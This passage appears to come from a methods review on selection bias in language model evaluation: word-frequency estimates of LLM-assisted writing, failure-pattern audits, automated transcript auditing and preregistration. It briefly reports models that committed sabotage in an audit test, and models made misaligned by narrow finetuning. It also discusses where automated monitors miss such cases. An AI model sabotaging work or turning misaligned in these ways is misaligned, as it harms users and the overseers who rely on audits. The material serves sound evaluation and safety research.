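In this case, sampling noise was probably a minor problem. With a million abstracts a year, the standard error of a single word's gap is at most about 0.2 points, even after allowing for noise in the extended line. The gap for "potential" is more than 20 times as large. The researchers also ran the same calculation on earlier years as a null run, and no word had a gap above 1 point from 2013 to 2019.

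During the Covid pandemic, words like "lockdown" jumped in frequency, with gaps of up to 3.7 points. The researchers therefore sorted the unusual words by hand into those about a paper's subject and those about its style, and used only the style words for 2024.

### A tighter bound and borrowed words

Two of the same researchers and a new colleague later developed a method that gives higher estimates. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, studied the full text of 1.19 million papers. Let β be the share of papers written with a model's help. Suppose a word appears in a share h of the papers written without a model and a share m of those written with one. Its share of all papers is then

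q = (1 − β)h + βm,

which gives

β = (q − h) / (m − h).

They could estimate h from earlier years but could not observe m. Since m cannot be more than 1, β must be at least

(q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The frequency gap is 17 points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues used 379 words from the earlier study rather than searching for new ones. They tried 19 limits on how common a word could be, discarded those that produced a standard error above 2.5 points, and kept the one that gave the highest estimate for 2025. By this method, 53% of abstracts and 77% of full papers from 2025 showed signs of a model's help, and the figure for full papers reached 89% in December.

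The 2025 figures use a limit set on the same data. The 2024 figures use a limit set on another year's data, but the words came from 2024 abstracts, probably including many from the papers being measured.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated collections of 100,000 texts with known β. The estimate was always within 2 points of the true value, so picking the best of 19 limits adds little error when a collection is that large. But the simulation did not involve extending a trend from past years, and an error in that trend can matter more. In the word set they used to compare countries, at least one word appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. The bound is 71% if the expected share for 2025 was still 83%, but it would be 58% if ordinary changes in style had raised that share to 88%.

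In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) also borrowed words from earlier studies. Gray divided 15 of them into four groups by how sharply their use had risen in Dimensions, a large database of papers, then measured the groups in the same database. Ten searches based on these groups gave estimates from 2.4% to 12.2% for 2024. Gray's overall figure of about 12% comes from the search with the highest estimate, which counted papers containing at least two of eight words.

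As a control, Gray ran the calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow" and found a surplus of only 0.6%. This is good evidence that changes in the database did not cause the rise. The control does not measure the effect of choosing the highest of ten estimates, because Gray did not choose the colors that way. But with about six million papers in 2024, chance alone could hardly have changed the result much.

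### Choosing on half the journals and measuring on the other half

The effect of selection is easier to see when a researcher measures the same words both ways, as Lee (2026) did in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* with 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Lee assigned each of 1,853 journals to half A or half B. Abstracts in the same journal share a style, so a random split of abstracts would have put that style in both halves.

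Lee ranked words by their frequency gap on half A, kept the top 20, and reported the largest gap among those 20 on half B. For comparison, Lee also searched half B without limiting the search to those 20 words. The table shows the measurements on half B for both approaches and for a version of Holzwarth and colleagues' method in which Lee chose the limit on word frequency in either half.

| Year | Largest word gap, words chosen on B | Largest word gap, words chosen on A | Holzwarth method, limit chosen on B | Holzwarth method, limit chosen on A |
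|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | no words qualified | no words qualified |
| 2024 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2025 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| 2026 | 16.3 points | 16.3 points | 81.1% | 72.1% |

The word gaps for 2024 to 2026 did not change. Luck does not seem to have decided which word came first, since it was the same word in both halves in each of those years. In 2026 it was a verb meaning "suggest", which appeared in 21.4% of all the abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. When Lee resampled whole journals to measure the uncertainty, the 95% range for this gap was 14.7 to 17.4 points. The gap is therefore more than 20 standard errors, while the selected tokens in the example of the identical models averaged 3.2 standard errors.

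In 2023, Korean abstracts showed no sign of language models, so the largest gap was mostly noise and drift. Selection seems to have added only about 0.1 points that year, but this estimate may be too low. The held-out figure is the highest of 20 gaps on half B, so it also involved selection, although Lee says it did not. Choosing a single word on half A would have been a stricter test. The largest gap on half A was 1.5 points, so selection could have added closer to half a point, although the two halves may also differ for other reasons.

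For groups of words, Lee did use the stricter test, choosing the whole group on half A. The 2026 group had 47 words, such as "function as" and "multi-layered". At least one of them appeared in 60.1% of abstracts in half B, compared with an expected 27.0%, a gap of 33.0 points after rounding. Lee repeated the procedure with 100 other random splits, and 90% of the gaps were between 31.2 and 33.8 points.

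The last two columns of the table show that selection can matter even with a strong signal. Choosing the limit on half B raised the 2025 estimate by 6.7 points and the 2026 estimate by 9.0. The formula divides by 1 − h, which makes errors larger when h is high. For 2026, the limit chosen on half B gave a group of words so common that Lee expected 94% of abstracts to contain one anyway. With h at 94%, an error of one point in h changes the estimate by 3.1 points. With the limit chosen on half A, h was 69.5%, and the same error would change the estimate by only 0.9 points.

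Searching for the highest estimate can therefore favor limits at which errors have the most effect. Lee cautions that part of the difference is ordinary variation between the halves. Each half also had only 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts a year. Holzwarth and colleagues simulated far larger collections, so their own figures probably contain less of this bias.

Selection would also matter more if the collection were small, the words rare or the trend weak. Suppose a researcher compares 500 abstracts from before ChatGPT with 500 from after it, and tests 10,000 words that each appear in 2% of abstracts. Even if nothing had changed, the word with the largest increase would show a gap of about 3.9 standard errors, or 3.4 percentage points. A researcher who chose that word would report that models had processed at least 3.4% of the abstracts when the true figure was zero.

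### Errors that both halves share

Splitting the journals into halves guards against chance differences that affect only one half, but not against a change that affects both. Before correcting for formatting, Lee found that the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected in a year before ChatGPT. Some journals had begun dividing their abstracts into sections, and this was one of the headings. A word search on half A would have found the phrase, and a check on half B would have confirmed it.

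Lee removed such headings and used null runs to measure the remaining drift. In the hardest case, Lee extended the trend from 2017 and 2018 to predict 2022, four years ahead, which is as far as the main analysis had to predict for 2026. A common word meaning "be the same" had a gap of 6.3 points, although ChatGPT had barely been released by the end of 2022. When Lee included only words at least 1.5 times as common as expected, the largest false gap fell to 2.2 points. The corresponding gap for 2026, measured on all the journals, was 16.1 points, so drift of this size could account for only a small part of it.

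A real change in vocabulary may also have causes other than language models. The Korean word for "structural" appeared in 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026. Lee had five models write, edit, rewrite or translate Korean abstracts under 16 conditions, and none used the word in more than 6% of abstracts. Authors may have used other tools or started to prefer the word themselves. Lee therefore calls the results conditional lower bounds, since they measure language model use only if the excess words come from models.

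Lee points out that regression to the mean could explain some of the changes over time. Several of the words that rose most in 2024 had become less common again by 2026. For example, the word for "contribute" appeared in 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 and 7.8% in 2026.

But the models also changed. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used "contribute" in 77% of the abstracts it was asked to write, and a Korean model from the same year used it in 72%. Two 2026 models writing abstracts of normal length used it in 6% and 20%. Regression to the mean would not produce this difference between older and newer models, so newer models probably account for some of the decline. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five models.

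### A score and its label read from the same characters

Checking a measure against a label can also be circular when both come from the same text. For example, researchers may compute a score from the opening of each answer, then test it against a label that a simple rule assigns from the same opening. The score and the label can agree because both depend on the same few words, even if neither measures what the researchers care about.

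In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026), two small models answered prompts from XSTest, a test of when models refuse requests. The score was meant to find prompts that only one model refused, and it measured how much the first 50 characters of the two answers differed. The proxy label marked a disagreement if only one answer contained a refusal phrase in those same 50 characters.

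Weon and Kang used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure agreement. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a real disagreement, above a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The score had an AUC of 0.985 against the keyword label, but only 0.592 against a judge's verdicts on the complete answers.

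One prompt asked for the best way to steal a car. One model began with "I cannot provide instructions", while the other began by introducing its thinking process and refused only later. The openings were very different, so the score was high. Only one opening contained a refusal phrase, so the keyword rule marked a disagreement. The judge read both answers in full and found that both were refusals. Of the 13 pairs that the keyword rule marked as disagreements, 11 were like this.

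This example illustrates the problem but does not prove it. Weon and Kang report that their verdict on this example does not hold when they test how sensitive it is to the labels. People disagree about what counts as a refusal, and the judge's decisions could also be wrong.

They therefore ran a more controlled test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one source. They could check whether these answers were correct, and they varied only the number of characters used to compute the score and the proxy label. With 50 characters, the score's AUC against the proxy label was 0.184 higher than its AUC against correctness. With 120 or more, the gap was at most 0.045. The score agreed most with the proxy label at 50 characters, where it ranked correct answers no better than chance. A researcher who looked only at that label would therefore have preferred the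 50-character version.

Unlike the false shifts between two identical models, this problem does not depend on luck. If a model always opens its refusals the same way, the score and the label will agree again on new prompts. Weon and Kang tested this explanation on OR-Bench, another set of prompts about refusals, by suppressing each model's stock openings. This removed most of the link between the score and the keyword label, while deleting the same amount of other text removed almost none.

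Computing the label from the whole answer only partly solves the problem, because the whole answer includes the opening, which the score also uses. Weon and Kang instead apply the same rule only to the text not used to compute the score. Even then, some agreement may remain, because the start of an answer helps predict the rest. On HotpotQA, at a 50-character cutoff, the score could still predict whether the answer string would appear later (AUC 0.634), but it could not rank answers by correctness. Researchers therefore also need to compare the score directly with what they want to measure.

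A shared opening does not always make a score misleading. If the first 50 characters settle whether an answer is correct, both the score and the label can properly rely on them. Weon and Kang found one such comparison in which their check raised no concern. Outsiders can rarely run the check because it requires the models' full answers. Weon and Kang could run it on only three of the eleven outside cases they examined, and none of the studies they sampled on routing (using such scores to decide which model should handle a prompt) had released the full answers.

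## How can one search for failure patterns without reporting chance ones?

A language model's errors will cluster by chance on some of the many features an auditor could notice, such as input length, topic or wording. If an auditor notices that many mistakes involve long inputs and then quotes the error rate on long inputs from the same run as evidence of a weakness, the pattern may be one of these chance clusters.

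Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for checking such explanations before reporting them. It tests yes-or-no properties of the items, such as whether the input is longer than the median. For each property, the auditor calculates

gap = error rate on items with the property − error rate on items without it.

### Setting a threshold with decoys

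JANUS works as follows:

1. Fix the list of properties before looking at the errors in the audit. If errors inspired the list, they must come from other items.
2. Split the items into a discovery half and a held-out half, and calculate each property's gap on the discovery half.
3. Make decoys. Pick a property at random and shuffle its yes and no labels among the items, leaving the errors where they are. The decoy has as many yes labels as the real property, but any gap it shows is due to chance.
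4. Use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep every property whose gap reaches it in either direction.
5. Recalculate the gaps on the held-out half. Report a property only if its gap has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough items on both sides of the comparison.

For a possible threshold τ, the estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

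JANUS uses decoys to estimate what share of the real properties with gaps above a threshold got there by chance. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Since 5% of the decoys reach 25 points, we would expect 0.5 of the 10 real properties to do so by chance, which is about 8% of the 6 that did. JANUS tries each real property's gap as a threshold and uses the smallest one that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

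### One audit with six patterns and two with none

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on an audit with a known difficulty. They gave 160 questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, each asking for a project's renewal code from a document of linked tables. In half the documents, one table listed the code next to the project. In the others, the model had to follow a long chain from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. It answered 102 questions correctly. In several of its errors, it stopped partway along the chain and gave the vendor's or subsidiary's code.

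They tested ten properties with 200 decoys and confirmed six. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Property | Discovery half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusingly similar rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
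| Needed rows near the end of their tables | −25 | −30 |

The three largest gaps shrank and the three smallest grew, as expected from regression to the mean. But each half had only 80 questions, so noise could also explain the changes. The fall from 67 to 48 points is about 1.6 standard errors. The first five properties all involve the long chain, so they are better treated as one finding.

Repantis and colleagues then audited samples from two public benchmarks whose true patterns were unknown. They tested seven properties on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 41 properties on 115 questions from LongBench v2, which tests reading long documents. No property reached the threshold on either benchmark.

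If Repantis and colleagues had used only a program that looks for groups with many errors, they would have had something to report. SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties, found a group of LongBench questions with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. They did not confirm this group on held-out questions, so some or all of the difference could be luck.

They did follow up another large gap, from a separate analysis of LongBench with 34 properties. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions dense with names and similar phrases, but only 5 points lower on such questions in the held-out half. Only one decoy in twenty had a gap above 32 points, but with 34 properties we would expect one or two gaps that large by chance, and this was the only one.

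### Standard tests do as well

Auditors can get the same protection without decoys. A permutation test considers every way of reassigning a property's labels among the items. Its p-value is the share of reassignments that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value for the density of names was 0.008, which would look convincing if the auditor had tested nothing else.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for the number of tests. It ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

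p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / L.

The procedure then keeps the first r properties. Under suitable conditions, the average share of false findings among them is at most q. After this correction, the p-value for the density of names was 0.28.

With q set to 10% and the same held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties in the first audit and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues also did 50,000 runs for each audit with the errors shuffled among the items, so any pattern found was due to chance. Benjamini–Hochberg reported at least one false pattern in 1.4% to 1.6% of these runs, depending on the audit, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS.

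The difference was largest on LongBench, where JANUS used 100 decoys for 41 properties. If one decoy reaches the threshold, the formula estimates 0.41 false findings, so a single property can pass only if its gap is larger than every decoy's. In a null run, the largest of the 141 gaps should belong to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). The measured rate of false discoveries before the held-out check was somewhat lower, at 23%, probably because many properties overlap. Using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false reports after the held-out check from 8.4% to 3.7%. An exact permutation test avoids this problem because it counts every possible shuffle.

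For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, the results from Repantis and colleagues give an auditor little reason to use decoys. The researchers do not claim that decoys are better than standard tests.

### Small audits miss real patterns

Finding no confirmed pattern in a small audit is weak evidence that none exists. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%. JANUS confirmed a 5-point gap at most 1.0% of the time, a 10-point gap at most 3.7%, and a 15-point gap between 3.8% and 9.7%. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the gap was 36 or 37 points in the simulations matching the first audit and MuSiQue, and 46 or 47 points in those matching LongBench.

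Splitting the items is part of the reason JANUS rarely confirmed the 15-point gap. If half the items have a property, the standard error of its gap is about 8 points with 160 items and 11 points with 80. An auditor who named a single property in advance could test it on all 160 items and would detect a 15-point gap at the 5% level a little under half the time. JANUS, which had ten candidate properties and required both halves to agree, confirmed the gap 8.7% of the time.

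More items would help with gaps above the 10-point minimum. For an 80% chance of passing the held-out check, Repantis and colleagues' approximation gives

items needed ≈ 0.71 / (p₁ − p₀ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)].

Here p₁ and p₀ are the true error rates with and without the property, c is the minimum gap, and π is the share of items with the property. If p₀ is 40% and half the items have the property, confirming a 20-point gap takes about 70 held-out items beyond those used for discovery, and confirming a 15-point gap takes about 280. A true gap exactly equal to the 10-point minimum would pass only about half the time however large the audit, and smaller gaps would pass less often as the audit grew.

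The result also depends on which items fall into each half. Repantis and colleagues repeated the analysis of the table questions with 200 random splits. They confirmed the long-chain property every time, but the combination of all three difficulties only 132 times. An auditor who kept trying new splits until a favorite pattern passed would bring back the selection bias that the split was meant to remove.

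### Categories that come from reading

JANUS can test only the properties on its list, and an auditor may not know what to list before reading the model's answers. Social scientists have the same problem when they ask people in an experiment to respond in their own words. They read the responses, work out categories, and then measure whether the treatment changed how often each category appears.

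Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue that researchers should not use the same documents to discover a category and to estimate an effect on it. One reason is the risk of overfitting, since text can be sorted in many ways and people are good at justifying a category after seeing it, even if it reflects only noise.

The other reason is that the categories depend on chance. Suppose two people would talk about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not, while two others would talk about polarization if treated and immigration if not. If only the first two receive the treatment, the researcher sees morals and immigration and creates two categories. If one person from each pair receives it, all four subjects appear and the researcher creates four. Different random assignments can therefore lead the researcher to measure different effects,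 so there is no fixed quantity to estimate. Similarly, an auditor who reruns a model may read different failures and invent a different category.

Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, like the split described earlier for labeling prompts. Researchers revise the categories freely on one part, then use the other part once, and only for estimating the effect.

The researchers followed this rule even when it meant repeating an experiment. In a survey experiment, 1,000 people read about a man who had entered the United States illegally, then wrote what they thought the government should do. Some also read that he had served earlier prison sentences, one for a violent crime. The researchers found and labeled topics in half the responses, but when they read the other half, which was for testing, they saw that some labels were inaccurate. Correcting the labels then would have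 meant using the test responses to choose the categories, so they ran the experiment again with 1,000 new responses. In the new test half, people who knew about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

The split can be uneven. In a study of 113,424 consumer complaints, Egami and colleagues used 10% to discover categories and the other 90% to estimate their effects.

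### Letting a language model propose the differences

A language model can search for the patterns. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) give a model two labeled groups of texts and ask it for themes that distinguish them, each with a scale for scoring. A person who doesn't know which group each text came from then scores texts the model hasn't seen on those scales, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores.

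They have a person judge which texts fit the theme because the model that proposed it may misapply it, and testing on fresh texts would not correct that. If the theme is "talks about cars" and the model also counts texts about boats, it may find a real difference between the groups that has nothing to do with cars.

To save labor, the model can score all the fresh texts while a person scores a random subset. The researchers estimate the model's error from the subset and subtract it:

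corrected difference = model's difference on all texts − (model's difference on subset − person's difference on subset).

Modarressi and colleagues tried the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one of them had sorted by personal interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed five themes from 100 of the abstracts, and a different researcher scored the other 100 on those themes from 0 to 3. The interesting abstracts averaged 1.45 for their focus on cause and effect, while the others averaged 0.24. The averages for networks and auctions were almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.38.

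Modarressi and colleagues count the other three themes as significant too, but the evidence for one of them is weak. Gemini had described the interesting papers as more concerned with microeconomics. The human scorer found less microeconomics in them than in the others, 0.55 compared with 0.89, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors. When Gemini scored the same abstracts, it found more microeconomics in the interesting papers, so a check that relied on its scores would have agreed with its description.

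In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate both steps to compare a model before and after a change. One language model reads pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. Another reads this description and a new answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates which version the answer fits better. Pope and colleagues then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

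They used this method on a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The first model described a difference for each of 135 sets of prompts about personality and values, and none of the descriptions passed the test. With another collection of prompts, which asked for completions about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed. The first model was asked for a difference each time and always gave one, so a fluent description is not evidence that a difference exists. Even a description that passes may be partly wrong, because the test shows only that the description helps the second model tell the versions apart.

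### Tools that surface the most striking transcripts

Automated auditing tools often select for extreme scores on purpose. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one language model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts. It then shows human reviewers the most concerning ones. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

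Reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior is a sensible way to look for rare problems. When Anthropic tested its audit on three models that committed sabotage, its automated auditor caught only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts.

One genuine transcript of sabotage shows that a model can commit sabotage under those conditions, however the auditor found it. It doesn't show how often the model does this or what causes it. If 15 of the 20 most concerning transcripts mention a deadline, deadlines may still be just as common in the harmless ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends first calculating how common a feature is for each outcome. If the auditor thought of deadlines while reading these transcripts, the comparison also needs to be made on new conversations.

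Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how many reported patterns are false without this step. They had language models search for patterns in other models' behavior, such as the dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. Averaged over their tasks, five existing search methods had estimated false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%.

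Madras and colleagues next reserved half of each method's queries for testing its proposals. This lowered the false discovery rate to around their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns with the same total number of queries.

Their own method, DISCO, recovers much of this loss by testing patterns during the search. It adds up the evidence for each pattern over several batches of new queries and drops unpromising patterns early. It also sets the standard of proof by the number of patterns actually tested, while the earlier correction used the largest number the search might have tested. On the text tasks, DISCO found an average of 7.1 true patterns per run, compared with 3.0 for the best existing method with testing added. It had no advantage on a task about drawing mirror images, where it found only about one.

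An auditor who can generate new conversations is therefore better off than one with 115 benchmark questions, who must set some of them aside to test a pattern. But the new conversations support claims only about the kind of prompts the tool writes, as Madras and colleagues caution.

Estimating how common a behavior is also requires looking at transcripts that the tool did not flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) allows auditors to choose transcripts for close reading either at random or by features such as their scores. Choosing by score is fine for getting ideas, but a rate needs a random sample from both groups:

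overall rate = share flagged × rate among flagged + share not flagged × rate among not flagged.

Suppose a tool flags 2% of transcripts, and a person reads 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones. If 20 of the flagged transcripts and none of the unflagged ones show the behavior, the estimated overall rate is 1.6%, and the tool seems to catch every case. If one of the 25 unflagged transcripts also shows it, the estimate rises to 5.5%, and the tool seems to catch only 29% of cases.

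*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a review of this kind, in which the reviewers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They had trouble finding the 100 confirmed cases they wanted, and their estimates of how many cases the tool caught had wide error ranges.

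## Which safeguards fit a language model evaluation?

The right safeguard depends on which kind of noise influenced the choice and whether the evaluator can still collect new data. Another answer from a language model costs far less than the extra hour in a brain scanner that a neuroscientist would need, but new answers solve only part of the problem.

### New answers to the same items

The cheapest safeguard is to run the chosen items again and report only the second run. This needs no new questions or answer keys.

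A rerun removes only generation noise, so it is nearly useless at temperature zero and is not enough if the claim extends to other items.

Evaluators can sometimes remove generation noise before selection. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct option as the score instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends this where possible because it reduces the variance as much as sampling infinitely many answers would. The method doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

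An evaluator who already has several answers per item can divide them at random into two piles, then choose with one pile and measure with the other. This is a simple case of data thinning, which splits each observation into independent parts. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for many kinds of data. If a model got 7 of 10 attempts right, a random 5 attempts might include 4 right answers, which leaves 3 right answers among the 5 attempts used for measurement. A single right-or-wrong answer cannot be split this way. Both piles come from the same items, so this method has the same limit as a rerun.

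### New items

A claim about questions in general requires either new items or a split of the existing ones into a selection set and a held-out set. An even split multiplies the standard error by √2. At 70% accuracy, it rises from 2.3 percentage points with 400 items to 3.2 with 200. The selection also gets worse because it uses fewer items.

A random split can fail if some items are closely related. The MGSM test contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. If an evaluator split its 2,500 questions at random, versions of almost every problem would end up in both halves. A prompt that happened to suit a problem in the selection half would then have the same accidental advantage in the held-out half. Evaluators should therefore keep all versions of a problem in the same half, and do the same with questions about one passage or prompts built from one template.

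Related items also make ordinary error bars too narrow. Miller found that accounting for shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, and accounting for shared passages made it about three times as large on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides a small example of splitting data into discovery and validation sets. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper measured how far such training had shifted three models toward harmful answers and away from harmless ones. The average shifts were between 0.41 and 0.47 on 50 discovery pairs of answers, which the researchers had curated from one model's outputs, and about 0.29 on ten validation pairs. Selection could explain the drop, but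 ten pairs are too few to rule out chance.

A held-out set also becomes a selection set once an engineer uses its results to revise a prompt.

### Swapping the halves

Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. The evaluator chooses on half A and measures on half B, then repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two results. This uses every item for measurement without measuring any choice on the items used to make it.

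Swapping the halves and averaging the results requires a second search. The average estimates how well the search procedure does with half the data, so if the two searches choose different prompts, it doesn't measure either prompt's performance. SIREN makes the same kind of estimate with many splits. The error bars are only approximate, because the noise in each half affects the choice of prompt in one result and the measurement in the other.

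As with the choice of voxels, the evaluator must repeat every step that depended on the data. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validating only the correlations would not have prevented the overfitting in their random-label experiment. Human judgment is hard to repeat this way, because a person who has read all the answers before writing any candidate prompts cannot forget half of them.

### Choosing by something unrelated to the noise

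Evaluators can keep all their data for measurement if they choose items without using the model's answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this in EMERGE, a 3,202-item test of emergent misalignment. They sorted the items into 15 subjects and dropped the items whose subject matched the model's training data, since bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not be a surprise. Because they selected by subject, luck in a model's answers could not affect which items remained.

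Another safeguard is to choose prompt wordings at random. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models with many prompts that meant the same thing but differed in wording or layout. The models' ranges of scores often overlapped, so someone could have picked a wording that favored one model over another. Lior and colleagues recommend drawing wordings at random and reporting the average and spread of the scores. They choose the number of wordings so that these figures have at least a 90% chance of being within a set margin of the values for all wordings. The extra runs cost money, and the results won't help an engineer find the best wording because they describe a typical one.

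The way evaluators choose questions can bias the results if it has a hidden connection to the outcome. For example, if they choose questions that one model failed, a related model may also do poorly on them because it shares the first model's weaknesses.

### Fixing the choice in advance

Researchers can also prevent circular selection by committing to their questions, prompts and analysis before they see any results. Publishing this plan or filing it with a registry is called preregistration.

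Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, included preregistered questions in their evaluation. Two later papers list 48 of these but differ on the number of free-form questions: *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) lists 8, and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) lists 24. If Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 before seeing any answers to them, they could not have picked them for producing shocking answers, so the 48 are a useful check on results from the smaller group.

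A fixed set can still be too small or too narrow. *Trait-space Monitoring* draws one answer per question, so each harmful answer among the 72 adds 1.4 percentage points to the rate. *Consistency Training* draws 1,000 answers per question, which nearly eliminates generation noise, but it covers only 56 questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same rate on the eight main questions could differ greatly in which harmful behaviors they showed.

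Preregistration is useful only if readers can check the plan against the results. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers stored the exact prompts, pass criteria and grading programs in a version-control system before collecting data, so that any later change would be visible. For many of its plans, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. It also lists a test that found nothing and one that the researchers never ran.

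Plans often change, and a good report describes the changes. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical advice, includes a table of deviations from its plan. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) had a stricter rule. After one recorded deviation, it labeled all the claims in the affected study "descriptive only".

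In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from a strong pull toward the number to a strong push away from it.

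A researcher could still try all the versions and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but this safeguard relies on an honest answer.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a rule that depends less on researchers' honesty. Researchers register the full procedure and a list of eligible model families, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. They cannot have tuned the procedure to that model, because it did not exist when they registered. In the period studied, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

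Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on 100 pairs of food diaries, asking models which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. They counted a false effect if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. By my count of their published results, this happened in 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and settings, or 24%. When they used the same settings with the next model, it happened again in 12 of the 44 cases, or 27%. Settings that had produced a false effect were therefore hardly more likely than others to produce one with the next model, which suggests that most of the effects were luck.

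Waiting for the next model suits studies that use a model as a tool, for example to label texts. It cannot confirm a claim about one particular model's behavior, because the next model may really behave differently.

### Null runs

For a null run, the evaluator can shuffle the labels that distinguish two conditions, or compare two sets of answers from the same model to the same prompt. In either case, the evaluator then repeats the whole procedure, including the selection.

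Null runs can also expose errors that are not caused by chance. Thomas and colleagues asked models to identify AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public language models were widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but up to 13% when given them in batches of ten. The true figure was presumably zero, so batching made the model a worse detector.

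Repeating a search hundreds of times takes computing time, and the evaluator must automate every step. A null run also misses problems that the null data do not contain. If one condition in the real comparison has longer prompts, a null run that compares two sets of answers to the same prompt will not reveal the effect of length. For 12 of their 13 training datasets, Domingues and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the wording of the training prompts alone did not explain the effect.

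Subtracting the null result from the real one usually corrects too much, because candidates with real effects fill some of the places that lucky candidates would otherwise take. The worked example below shows how large this error can be.

### Correcting the number without new data

If no new data are available, the simplest correction is shrinkage, which uses the reliability formula given earlier to move the winner's score toward the average. If 20 prompts average 60%, the best scores 72%, and the reliability is 0.5, the corrected score is 66%. Shrinkage depends on a good estimate of reliability, and it can be badly wrong if one prompt really is far better than the rest. For leaderboards, the bootstrap correction described earlier serves the same purpose.

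Data thinning offers another way if the errors are roughly normal and the standard error is known. For each candidate, draw a random number z from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the candidate's standard error. Then calculate

score for choosing = score + z

score for reporting = score − z.

Random error in the original score shifts both numbers in the same direction, while z shifts them in opposite directions. The resulting correlations cancel, so the two numbers have independent errors. The method also protects against item-sampling noise if the standard error includes it. Each number has 1.41 times the original standard error, the same as a score computed on half the data.

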